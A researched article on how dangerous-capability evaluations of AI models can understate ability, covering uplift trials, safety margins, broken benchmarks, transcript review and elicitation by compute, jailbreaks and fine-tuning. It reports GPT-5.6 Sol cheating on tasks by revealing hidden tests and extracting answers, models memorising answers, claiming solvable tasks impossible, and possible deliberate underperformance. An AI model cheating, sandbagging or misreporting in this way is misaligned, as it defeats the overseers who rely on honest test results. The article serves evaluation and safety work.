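After seeing how few had finished, the researchers pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The two intervals have the same upper end by coincidence.) The data are therefore compatible with AI reducing novices' success rate by a quarter and with AI more than doubling it. The same analysis gave a chance of about 85 per cent that AI helped at least a little. The trial is good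 evidence against a tenfold effect, but a developer would be wrong to cite it as showing no uplift.

The trial had too few successes to detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without the models and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. Suppose someone thought beforehand that the models had a 20 per cent chance of doubling the odds and an 80 per cent chance of doing nothing. By Bayes' rule, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, learning only that the result was not significant should lower the 20 per cent to about 14. By a standard approximation, a trial would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the doubling.

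On other measures, the models seem to have helped somewhat. Of the people who had them, 69 per cent completed the cell culture task, against 55 per cent of those who did not, though this difference also fell just short of statistical significance. People with the models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, likewise describes a positive trend that was not statistically significant. Such partial progress would be more worrying in a threat model where an attacker has years instead of eight weeks.

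On the other hand, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to acquire materials or combine the tasks into one project. Even so, few completed the core tasks, which is somewhat reassuring about novices, with or without AI.

The trial is also out of date. Its models came from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the result to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks to find where they had failed. Part of one task was choosing materials and a method, which participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 completed the task, so the obstacle appeared to be a lack of practical skill. But many of the 56 had also requested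 wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 had a combination that could have worked, so up to 41 per cent of those with a workable plan succeeded.

If bad advice from the models was part of why participants failed, better models may remove that obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. A new trial still might not find a large effect, because people who avoided the early mistakes might have failed later. But a developer can't apply the null result to a newer model without checking whether that model fails for the same reasons.

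Repeating the trial for every model would be slow. According to METR (2026), it took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. METR thinks cost is less of a barrier than people assume, because it estimates that two biology benchmarks, VCT and LAB-Bench, cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Both figures are higher than SecureBio's general estimate for benchmarks, and they suggest that time is the greater obstacle. By the time a year-long study is finished, developers will usually have replaced the models it tested.

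The trial gave forecasters reason to revise their estimates. Before the results, surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate prediction) had predicted that 12 per cent would complete the core tasks without the models and 27 per cent with them, far above what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that respondents' estimates of biological risk moved closer together once they knew the results, though they also saw one another's forecasts, which may explain some of the agreement. They predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. The interval from the 2025 trial makes a fivefold effect on a typical task unlikely for the models of that time.

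### How far below the threshold is far enough

Even a good test's results become outdated. A developer therefore needs a safety margin between a model's measured ability and the dangerous level, large enough to cover measurement error, skill the testers failed to draw out, and improvement before the next test.

Suppose experts judge that a model becomes dangerous when it can solve 60 per cent of a set of tasks, and a new model solves 15 out of 50, or 30 per cent. With only 50 tasks, the true rate could be as high as about 41 per cent because of sampling error. Better prompts and tools might add 15 points, and further training over the next six months another 10, bringing the total to 66 per cent, which is above the threshold. These figures are invented, and the three worst cases may not occur together. Still, a developer that reports only the 30 per cent leaves out most of what a reader needs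 to judge whether the model is far enough below the threshold.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, give a mathematical reason to expect late warnings. They place danger on a single scale and estimate a model's level as the highest one at which it passes a test. Since they assume that a model always fails tests above its true level, the estimate can be too low but never too high. If the tests are equally sensitive all along the scale, with a constant detection rate *k*, the probability of noticing that a model at level *y* has crossed a threshold *T* is:

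1 − e^(−*k*(*y* − *T*))

When the model crosses the threshold, *y* equals *T* and the probability is zero. It reaches 95 per cent only when the model is about 3/*k* past the threshold. Under these assumptions, the estimate falls short of the truth by about 1/*k* on average, so to have a 95 per cent chance of a warning in time, the developer would have to set its alarm below the dangerous level by three times that amount. If tests understate ability by 5 points on average, the alarm would have to be set 15 points below that level.

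Real threats don't line up on one scale, and nobody knows *k*, so the formula is more useful for understanding the problem than for setting a number. Bova and colleagues use it to recommend dividing effort between tests near the models' current level and tests of more severe dangers. A developer with only the first kind could fail to notice how far a new model had advanced.

A margin in percentage points doesn't show how soon a model might cross it, because ten points may take a year at one stage and a month at another. Some developers have instead expressed the margin in effective compute. Suppose an early-warning skill appears at one-sixth of the effective compute at which the danger begins, and the developer tests after every fourfold increase. A model that only just lacks the warning skill at one test can have grown at most fourfold by the next, so it will still be below the dangerous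 level. The remaining factor of 1.5 has to cover any other gains in ability, such as those from new tools or prompting methods. If those gains equaled a doubling of compute, the total increase would be eightfold, and the model would become dangerous between tests.

The sixfold figure is the margin Anthropic dropped in 2024. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains why any such buffer is hard to justify. The gap between the warning skill and the dangerous one may be so much smaller than expected that the model crosses it before the next test. There may also be no gap, because one advance can make both skills appear together, and in that case testing more often would not help.

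Without a fixed buffer, developers depend on forecasts of how much their models will improve before the next test. A developer can check these forecasts by publishing the scores it expects and comparing them with the next results. Outsiders can then learn how large its errors usually are and how much margin it should have left.

### Whether tests can set an upper limit

Barnett and Thiergart have a more basic objection to treating failure as evidence of inability. They argue that evaluations can set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have got the best out of it.

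Barnett and Thiergart's main example is a test of whether a model can exploit a common type of software flaw. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 per cent of the flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model with part of a dangerous skill might pick up the missing part from material in a user's prompt, so a model that fails on every component might still succeed at the whole task.

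Kaur's mathematics supports them in one case, where the question is whether any method at all could get a certain output from a model, and only a very rare method would work. A model that could produce the output will then fail almost as reliably as one that couldn't, so failures, however many there are, barely change the odds that the model can produce it.

The best reply is that a developer making a safety case only has to show that particular attackers, with given resources, can't get dangerous help from the model before a certain date. A model's failures can support this claim because testers can try the methods those attackers would use, and measure how often the methods work on a model known to have the skill. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle for misuse, but in 2024 they thought it extremely likely that actual evaluations were missing important threats or skills.

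The limit holds only if testers keep the advantage they get from using a version of the model without safety training, or from training it specifically for the dangerous task. They lose that advantage if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, since attackers can then do the same. Publication also removes the end date, because people can keep improving a published model indefinitely and the developer can't withdraw it after a worrying new result.

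Even with that advantage, testers may be much less capable than a state. Barnett and Thiergart suggest this gap matters less while models remain below expert level, because a state could more easily use its own experts than get similar work out of a weak model. They make an exception for automation, since even a model that is mediocre at hacking can be dangerous if it can attack thousands of targets cheaply.

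The developer also needs some basis for estimating how much attackers' methods could improve. One way is to rerun older models with the newest methods and record how much their scores rise. If the largest rise on similar tasks were 20 points, a model 40 points below the dangerous level would have a reasonable margin. But GPT-4 Turbo's first-attempt score rose by 66 points, and few models of concern are that far below a dangerous level. An upper limit on improvement is therefore easiest to defend for weak models facing amateur attackers over a few months. This argument doesn't cover a model acting on its own.

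## Flaws in test design that hide a capability

A flawed test can make a model seem to lack a dangerous skill that it has, so a developer that reads only the scores can mistake its own errors in test design for evidence of safety.

### How a capable model comes to fail

Some tasks can't be solved from the instructions. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The model has to fix a fault in a program, and hidden tests check the result. In one problem, a mathematical function misses a root of an equation. The programmer who originally repaired it fixed two other faults in the function at the same time. The problem description mentions only the missing root, but the hidden tests check all three repairs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that models often fix the described fault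 correctly and fail anyway.

Other tasks are solvable in principle but not on the machine where the model has to work. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaves out 16 of the benchmark's 500 problems because they don't run reliably on Epoch's systems. Typically, the tests need network access or the project needs conflicting software versions.

Testers can accidentally hide a capability while trying to prevent cheating. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, decided to run its coding tests fully offline. Models then can't look up the answers, but any task that depends on a download becomes impossible. Written rules can have a similar effect. In a test of exploiting known software vulnerabilities, CAISI originally told models not to look up any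 additional information, although a human researcher would often download the software's source code. It changed the rule because a model that obeyed might look less capable than it would be in realistic conditions.

Errors in an answer key lower the best models' scores the most. When the key is wrong, a model can get the mark only by luck or by making the same mistake. A weak model would have failed the question anyway. Errors on very hard questions may go unnoticed for a long time because few people can check the answers.

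Graders can also reject correct work. Another SWE-bench Verified problem involves changing a program that draws diagrams of code. The hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the problem description, so a working solution that uses a different name fails.

Most automatic graders can't distinguish a model that tried and failed from one that declined to try. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the grader checks only whether the model submitted the hidden string, so a refusal and a failed attempt both score zero. Some refusals are explicit. Others look much more like inability, because the model starts the task, then says it is impossible or asks the user for help.

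Limits on time or tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) can cut off an attempt that would have succeeded. FrontierMath, a set of exceptionally hard mathematics problems, allows a million tokens per problem and 30 seconds for each calculation the model runs, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Such limits keep costs down and make models easier to compare. But an attacker could leave a calculation running overnight, so a developer shouldn't treat a failure caused by a 30-second limit as evidence that the model lacks the skill.

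A test that works as intended can still mislead if its pass mark is higher than the threat requires. A model that breaks into a practice server on one attempt in ten may be dangerous, because attackers can keep trying, but it fails a test that requires success at least half the time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* used a pass mark much better suited to this threat, counting a hacking task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

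Other faults in a test can also make its pass mark misleading. If 30 per cent of the tasks are impossible, no model can reach a pass mark of 75 per cent. A model that scores 45 per cent has solved 64 per cent of the solvable tasks (0.45 / 0.7). If a model becomes dangerous when it can solve 60 per cent of those tasks, this one is already past that level, but the developer will report that it is comfortably below the pass mark.

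### What audits of benchmarks have found

Three audits in 2026 measured how common such faults are in well-known benchmarks. All three benchmarks were built to test general programming or mathematical ability, not dangerous skills. They still matter for safety decisions because OpenAI describes tracking progress in autonomous programming as an important part of its Preparedness Framework.

In February, OpenAI published its audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details of one particular solution, and in 18.8 per cent, they checked for features that the problem description didn't mention. The remaining 5.1 per cent had other faults.

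The 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16 per cent of the 500. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the problems were invalid. If nobody could legitimately pass those 82, the highest honest score would be about 84 per cent. The best published score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent over six months, and this slow progress may have been largely due to flaws in the benchmark rather than limits in the models' ability.

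That ceiling is only approximate, because models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a feature that the description didn't ask for, and GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning the release that had added it. Memorised answers raise a score and broken tests lower it, so an overall score can look plausible even when both affect it.

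OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July after auditing that benchmark as well. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspect. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of them broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark), while engineers working separately, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken.

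Models can still pass some broken tasks. The leading models had passed 80.3 per cent of SWE-bench Pro tasks, so if 30 per cent were broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so incomplete work passes and models look more capable than they are. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the full set, which put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 per cent. That range is more relevant than the 30 per cent to an argument that models lack a capability.

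FrontierMath had the most errors, although expert mathematicians had written and vetted its problems. In May, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. In June, it released a revised set with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42 per cent of the original 350. It did not publish how many had wrong answers and how many had faulty wording.

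These rates understate the problem for a developer that relies on failures to show that a model lacks a capability. Suppose 10 out of 100 tasks are impossible. A model that can do 20 per cent of the sound tasks fails 82 tasks in total, and the broken ones account for only 12 per cent of those failures. A model that can do 80 per cent of the sound tasks fails 28, and the broken ones account for 36 per cent. At 95 per cent, they account for more than two-thirds. The same tests can therefore be reliable enough for weak models but become unreliable as models improve.

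### Faults in tests of dangerous skills

Much less is public about how often dangerous-capability tests are faulty. The best evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which examined its private set of 71 hacking tasks. Nine models, released between February 2024 and May 2025, tried each task ten times, for a total of 6,390 attempts. The institute then searched the transcripts, the full records of what each model wrote and did, for signs that the scores were wrong.

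One model refused to engage in at least 30 per cent of its 710 attempts, ten at each of 71 tasks. It repeatedly sent an apology through the tool meant for submitting answers, and called that tool 60,000 times in all. The institute described this as a serious fault that limited what it could claim about the model. The seriousness depends on how the refusals were spread across tasks. If the model refused at random on 30 per cent of attempts, it almost certainly made a real attempt at every task, since the chance of refusing all ten attempts at a given task is about six in a million. If it refused the same tasks every time, the evaluation did not test its ability on roughly 21 of the 71.

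Other models gave up in less obvious ways. On ten tasks that no model solved, between 20 and 60 per cent of the messages from three models were claims that the task was impossible, requests for information or instructions to the user. The same three used a tool in fewer than 75 per cent of their messages, although the set-up called for one nearly every time. Whenever a model did not use a tool, the software sent a reminder to continue, which took up part of the model's limited working memory. Two models hardly used their extended reasoning mode even though the testers had set it to high.

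The institute could not tell whether the models would have solved more tasks without these problems. Its figures are therefore rates of suspect attempts, and the rate of false negatives may be much lower. The figures also come from one set of tasks, and the refusals were heavily concentrated in one developer's models.

METR used its suite of software tasks to judge whether GPT-5 could carry out any of METR's three main threat models. Sparkco's *Implications of GPT-5 Benchmark Saturation*, a vendor's blog post, reports that about 25 to 35 per cent of GPT-5's failures were spurious and that METR raised its estimate of the model's ability after excluding five faulty tasks. This second-hand account should carry little weight, but the rate is in the range that the benchmark audits would suggest.

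### From 42 to 95 per cent

CORE-Bench shows how much fixing an evaluation can raise a score. It tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of a published scientific paper from its code and data. In late November 2025, the researchers who run its leaderboard reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42 per cent, and a few days later they declared that the same model had solved the benchmark.

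Kapoor (2025), in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, reports that the model's score rose from 42 to 78 per cent when Nicholas Carlini, an outside researcher, replaced the leaderboard's standard scaffold with Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent software. Carlini also found grading errors. The researchers then checked the model's answers by hand, accepted its work on eight tasks and removed a ninth that was impossible to complete because the web address for its dataset no longer worked. This raised the score to 95 per cent, with two failures. The public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives the three scores as 42.2, 77.8 and 95.5 per cent.

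About two-thirds of the gain came from the scaffold, which is partly a matter of elicitation. The grading errors are more surprising, because the researchers had tried to prevent them. They had run every task three times and accepted any answer within a statistical range of their own results. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the range had zero width, so the grader marked answers wrong for tiny rounding differences. It also rejected answers that the model had reached by a valid method the researchers had not expected.

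When the benchmark was built, the best agents scored around 20 per cent, and these faults made little difference. They were noticed only when a model was good enough to run into them. This is unfortunate for a dangerous-capability test, because the errors lower the score most when the model is close to the level that should trigger safeguards.

### When the scoring rule decides the result

Even when a test works properly, testers sometimes have to decide how to score an attempt that fits neither pass nor fail. METR (2026) faced this problem in June 2026 while estimating the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software.

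METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol planted code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
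|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that under the standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, Sol would be roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. But this rule can produce false negatives, just as counting refusals as failures can, because a model that cheats on a task hasn't shown that it couldn't do the task honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with engineering it never did. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

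How much the choice of rule matters depends on the threshold. All three estimates are above eight hours, the top of the range in Anthropic's former checkpoint for automated research, so a developer using that checkpoint could hardly have ruled out the skill under any of the rules. A developer with a threshold of 40 hours, a working week, could have reported from the same attempts that the model was below the threshold or far above it, depending on the rule.

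Whether a faked result counts as a success should depend on the threat being tested. A faked result is worth little if the concern is that a model will automate AI research, and there is a good case for not counting it. But if the concern is that a model will break out of a restricted environment or attack other systems, finding and exploiting bugs is itself the dangerous skill, so a developer needs a separate score for each threat.

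METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but the time-horizon test contributed little to ruling out the threat. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it understood this as a check for confidential information and changed none of its conclusions.

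### Checking the test before believing the failure

A developer should begin with positive controls, because they can expose a fault in the test before the new model takes it. The simplest control is to check that the grader accepts a known correct solution. A better one is to have an expert or a reference model take the full test with the same instructions, tools and limits as the new model. If a control fails, the developer should reject the test.

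A control that succeeds proves only that one route to a solution works. Every SWE-bench problem comes with a human programmer's fix that the hidden tests were written to accept, yet OpenAI's reviewers found 82 problems whose tests or descriptions were seriously flawed. The CORE-Bench researchers' three runs of each task were positive controls too. Controls also go out of date, as the dead web address shows. A control performed by a human expert won't reveal that a model will refuse the task.

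Human baselines extend this to a group of people whose level of skill is known. If several competent people fail the same task, testers should suspect the task. But people who fail a hard question may simply not know the answer. The virologists' low scores on the Virology Capabilities Test could have meant that the questions were hard or that the answer key was poor. GPT-5.5's much higher score suggested that the key was sound. Baselines are also expensive for long tasks, and volunteers may interpret vague instructions as the test's designers intended only because they share the designers' background.

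After a test, someone has to read the transcripts of the model's failures. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a joint guide by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI, METR and other organisations, sets out current practice. Since nobody can read everything, it suggests choosing transcripts where a fault is most likely: attempts that ended near a token limit or hit tool errors, tasks the model was expected to solve, tasks with very different results from one attempt to the next, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. Reading only failures can reveal reasons to raise a score but none to lower it. The guide also recommends reading some successes, particularly very short ones, which may have used a shortcut.

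Software can search the remaining transcripts, but simple searches miss a lot. In the guide's worked example, a model did unexpectedly badly on hacking tasks, and a few transcripts showed it declining steps as too dangerous. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found some refusals but missed others that were worded differently. CAISI therefore uses several AI models as reviewers, compares their verdicts and has people check what they flag. The AI reviewers became considerably more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution to each task.

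This kind of review costs little compared with a laboratory trial. The UK AI Security Institute paid about £30 to check 90 long transcripts for one type of problem. At that rate, checking all 6,390 would cost about £2,100, and probably less, because successful attempts tend to be shorter.

Readers often can't tell from a transcript what a model could have done. A model that needed only one more instruction to succeed may look hopelessly lost, and one that underperforms on purpose may appear to be trying. For one model, the institute's search for set phrases found usage-policy warnings in 31 per cent of transcripts, while its AI reviewers, who read individual messages from a smaller sample, found almost nothing wrong. The two methods measured different things, so the results don't contradict each other, but a tester who had used only the AI reviewers might have considered the model's scores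 sound.

The next step is to sort the failures by cause. Dubois and colleagues separate faults in the environment from the model's own behaviour and advise testers to deal with the environment first, because faults there can distort everything else. A developer can then report a range instead of a single score. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts. It succeeds in 20, refuses in 25, hits a broken server in 10, runs out of tokens in 5, and fails through its own errors in 40. The usual score is 20 per cent. Among the 60 attempts that ran properly, it is 33 per cent. If the other 40 would all have succeeded, it is 60 per cent. The developer has to resolve those 40 if its threshold is 50 per cent, but not if it is 70 per cent.

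Sorting depends on judgement. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the engineers' labels overlapped with the AI review's in 74 per cent of the cases the review had flagged, and the engineers more often found several faults in one task. An attempt can also fail for more than one reason. If a model makes a bad mistake and the server then crashes, it isn't obvious which category the attempt belongs in.

Re-running a test after fixing it is the only direct way to learn whether a flaw was hiding a capability. The UK AI Security Institute's case study doesn't include such a re-run, so it doesn't show what the model that refused could do. When a model refuses, the fix is usually to test a version without the normal safeguards. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently for purposes like this.

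Repairing a test can also distort its results. A clearer instruction may give away part of the solution, and a developer that hopes to release its model may stop looking for faults once the score is high enough to seem credible but still below the threshold. It would be better to decide in advance which faults justify a re-run. A test can still be flawed after one round of repairs. SWE-bench Verified was itself the result of a repair in 2024, when OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench to remove unfair ones. At the time, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* cited the danger of underestimating models in important risk categories as a reason to examine evaluations carefully.

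Comparing the new model's results with those of weaker and stronger models can reveal remaining faults in a test. If a strong model fails a task that weaker models solve, it may have refused or had trouble with the scaffold. On CORE-Bench, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 did far worse with the standard scaffold than with Claude Code, while the older Opus 4.1 did better with the standard scaffold, scoring 51 per cent against 42. If every model fails a task, the task may be broken. NIST has shown how statistical models fitted to 22 language models' results can estimate each question's difficulty, which would help testers find questions with unusual results.

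Comparing models works poorly for the most advanced one, since there is no stronger model to show that a task is possible. It also misses faults that affect every model alike, such as a broken harness. The FrontierMath revision raised scores generally but left the ranking of models broadly unchanged, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which summarises Epoch's posts. The ranking alone would therefore hardly have revealed the errors. A developer making an inability argument needs to know how far a model is from a fixed level of danger, so an error that lowers every score equally is as bad as any other.

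Official guidance on these checks is recent and voluntary. The UK AI Security Institute advises testers to look for positive evidence that an experiment measured what they intended, use more than one method, and publish the results of their checks with the scores. CAISI also recommends sharing transcripts where possible, or at least the settings and review methods. NIST has drafted a broader guide to automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, and CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on it until the end of March 2026. In July, a best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, referred readers to that guide and to an example protocol by METR for the problems specific to testing agents. The NAAIMES document does not cover how to build evaluations or interpret their results, so a developer that wants to infer from a low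 score that a model lacks a capability still has to justify that inference itself.

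## Whether the testers drew out the model's full ability

A well-chosen test with no faults can still give a low score if the testers did too little elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's abilities. Nobody can try every method, so the developer has to claim that its testers elicited the model at least as well as the attackers in the threat model could.

The EU Code of Practice asks for roughly this. Signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that match both the abilities of likely attackers and the way people will use the model, according to a November 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology.

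### What each attacker can do

The methods differ in how many people can use them.

| Method | What it involves | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Rewording the request, giving examples, asking for step-by-step reasoning | Anyone who can use the model |
| Repeated attempts | Asking many times and keeping the best answer | Anyone, though it helps most if they can recognise a good answer |
| Tools and scaffolds | Connecting the model to a search engine, a code editor or software that manages long tasks | Anyone who can write or download the software |
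| Longer computation | Letting the model work through more tokens | Anyone who can pay |
| Fine-tuning | Training the model further on examples of the task | Customers of a fine-tuning service, thieves, and everyone if the weights are public |
| Removing refusals | Using a jailbreak, or training the refusals away | Anyone with a working jailbreak, and anyone who can fine-tune freely |

Safeguards hold attackers back less than developers might hope. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out that jailbreaks keep working on new models and that researchers have easily got around the moderation on fine-tuning services. Their example is Gemini 1.5. Google's published tests for dangerous capabilities used only the version with safeguards, yet its cloud service let customers fine-tune the model on any data they liked.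 A paying customer could therefore have had a more compliant model than the testers did, so the claim about effort fails in that case even if the testers worked hard.

### Repeated attempts and larger budgets

Some of the best-known gains from elicitation are out of date. Prompting models to reason step by step once made a large difference, but current models have a reasoning mode that testers can turn up. GPT-4 Turbo gained a lot from better scaffolds in 2024, but both the models and the standard scaffolds have changed since then, so developers can't assume that a new model would gain as much.

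*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent measurements from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The researchers ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They raised the token limits far above the smallest budgets in common use, let the model submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and replaced earlier steps with a summary when the model's working memory filled up. Each model made ten attempts at every task. In five of them it received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other five it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved.

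| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Budget in the study | Gain from the larger budget (points) | Gain from repeated submissions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
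| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two gains overlap because a model that submits more answers also uses more tokens, so adding them would count some of the improvement twice. The FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems, and the gain from a larger budget varied widely between models.

On the two software benchmarks, larger budgets added little because the most generous published tests already allow millions of tokens. HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, yet extra tokens hardly helped there either, although extra submissions did. A developer therefore can't assume that the gain on one test will be the same on another.

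The gains from repeated submissions also depend on whether the person using the model can tell which answer is right. McFadyen and colleagues credited the model with its best answer, even if it later replaced that answer with a worse one. An attacker would get the full benefit only if they could pick out the right answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether it was right and 9.3 when it wasn't. Hackers usually get such feedback from the target, but people making a pathogen often don't. Testers should therefore probably give feedback in hacking tests, and could reasonably report biology results both with and without it.

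Testers also have to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on one long attempt or several short ones. Splitting the budget worked better on question-and-answer tests than on tasks where the model has to work on a computer over many steps, so ten short attempts at a hacking task are no substitute for a long one.

### How computation changes the result in hacking

More computation makes a big difference in cyberattacks. In March 2026, AISI published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, for which it and the security company Irregular reran some of their private tests with much larger token limits. Until late 2025, models had tended to get stuck early, so a bigger budget mostly added expense without improving results. Newer models could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual budget. They solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50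 million tokens.

The success rate rose by about the same number of points each time the token budget doubled. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent at 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, and on the same trend the model would reach about 35 per cent at 100 million. A developer that stopped testing at 2 million would report that the model almost always fails.

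Cost is a weak reason to stop there. The average run at the 50-million limit cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. At the average price, five runs at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. Attackers can afford repeated runs too. If a run costs $10 and one in twenty works, each success costs $200 on average.

Irregular proposes this cost per success as a guide to how much computation testers should allow. It is high when the budget is too small for the model to succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest point is where an attacker gets the best value, but a developer who wants to claim that the model can't do the task shouldn't stop testing there. An attacker who badly wants to break into one particular network may pay far more than the minimum, so the test should continue until extra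 computation stops helping.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect with an 80 per cent time horizon, the length of task a model can complete four times out of five rather than half the time. For the strongest models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. If a developer had set its threshold at eight hours, these models would have been below it at the lower limit and above it at the higher one. AISI had earlier found that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the lower limit, so a sevenfold difference equals about 13 months of progress.

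A fixed budget also cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that a model uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. The variation around this trend is large, and AISI has checked it only on hacking and software tasks, but those matter most for autonomous attacks.

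These gains require money rather than expertise. AISI found that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 per cent on The Last Ones and a simulated attack on an industrial control system, and that this took no particular technical skill from the person running the model. Testers therefore need large token budgets whether the threat model concerns amateurs or professionals.

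If scores are still rising when the test stops, they are only a lower limit on what the model can do. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they examined on AISI's shorter hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, two of the five models levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have done so because it reached the limit of its ability early, and Claude Mythos Preview seems to have done so because it had already completed a large share of the steps. AISI had reported that an earlier version of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. Only a curve that flattens at a low level, like Sonnet 4.5's, helps show that a model lacks an ability. Even then, a different scaffold might let the same model use the extra tokens.

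### Removing refusals and training on the task

To avoid mistaking refusals for inability, developers need a "helpful-only" version of the model, which attempts whatever the user asks. Bowen and colleagues note that such a version doesn't always exist, because developers often teach a model to refuse while teaching it other things. Developers may have to build one for the tests.

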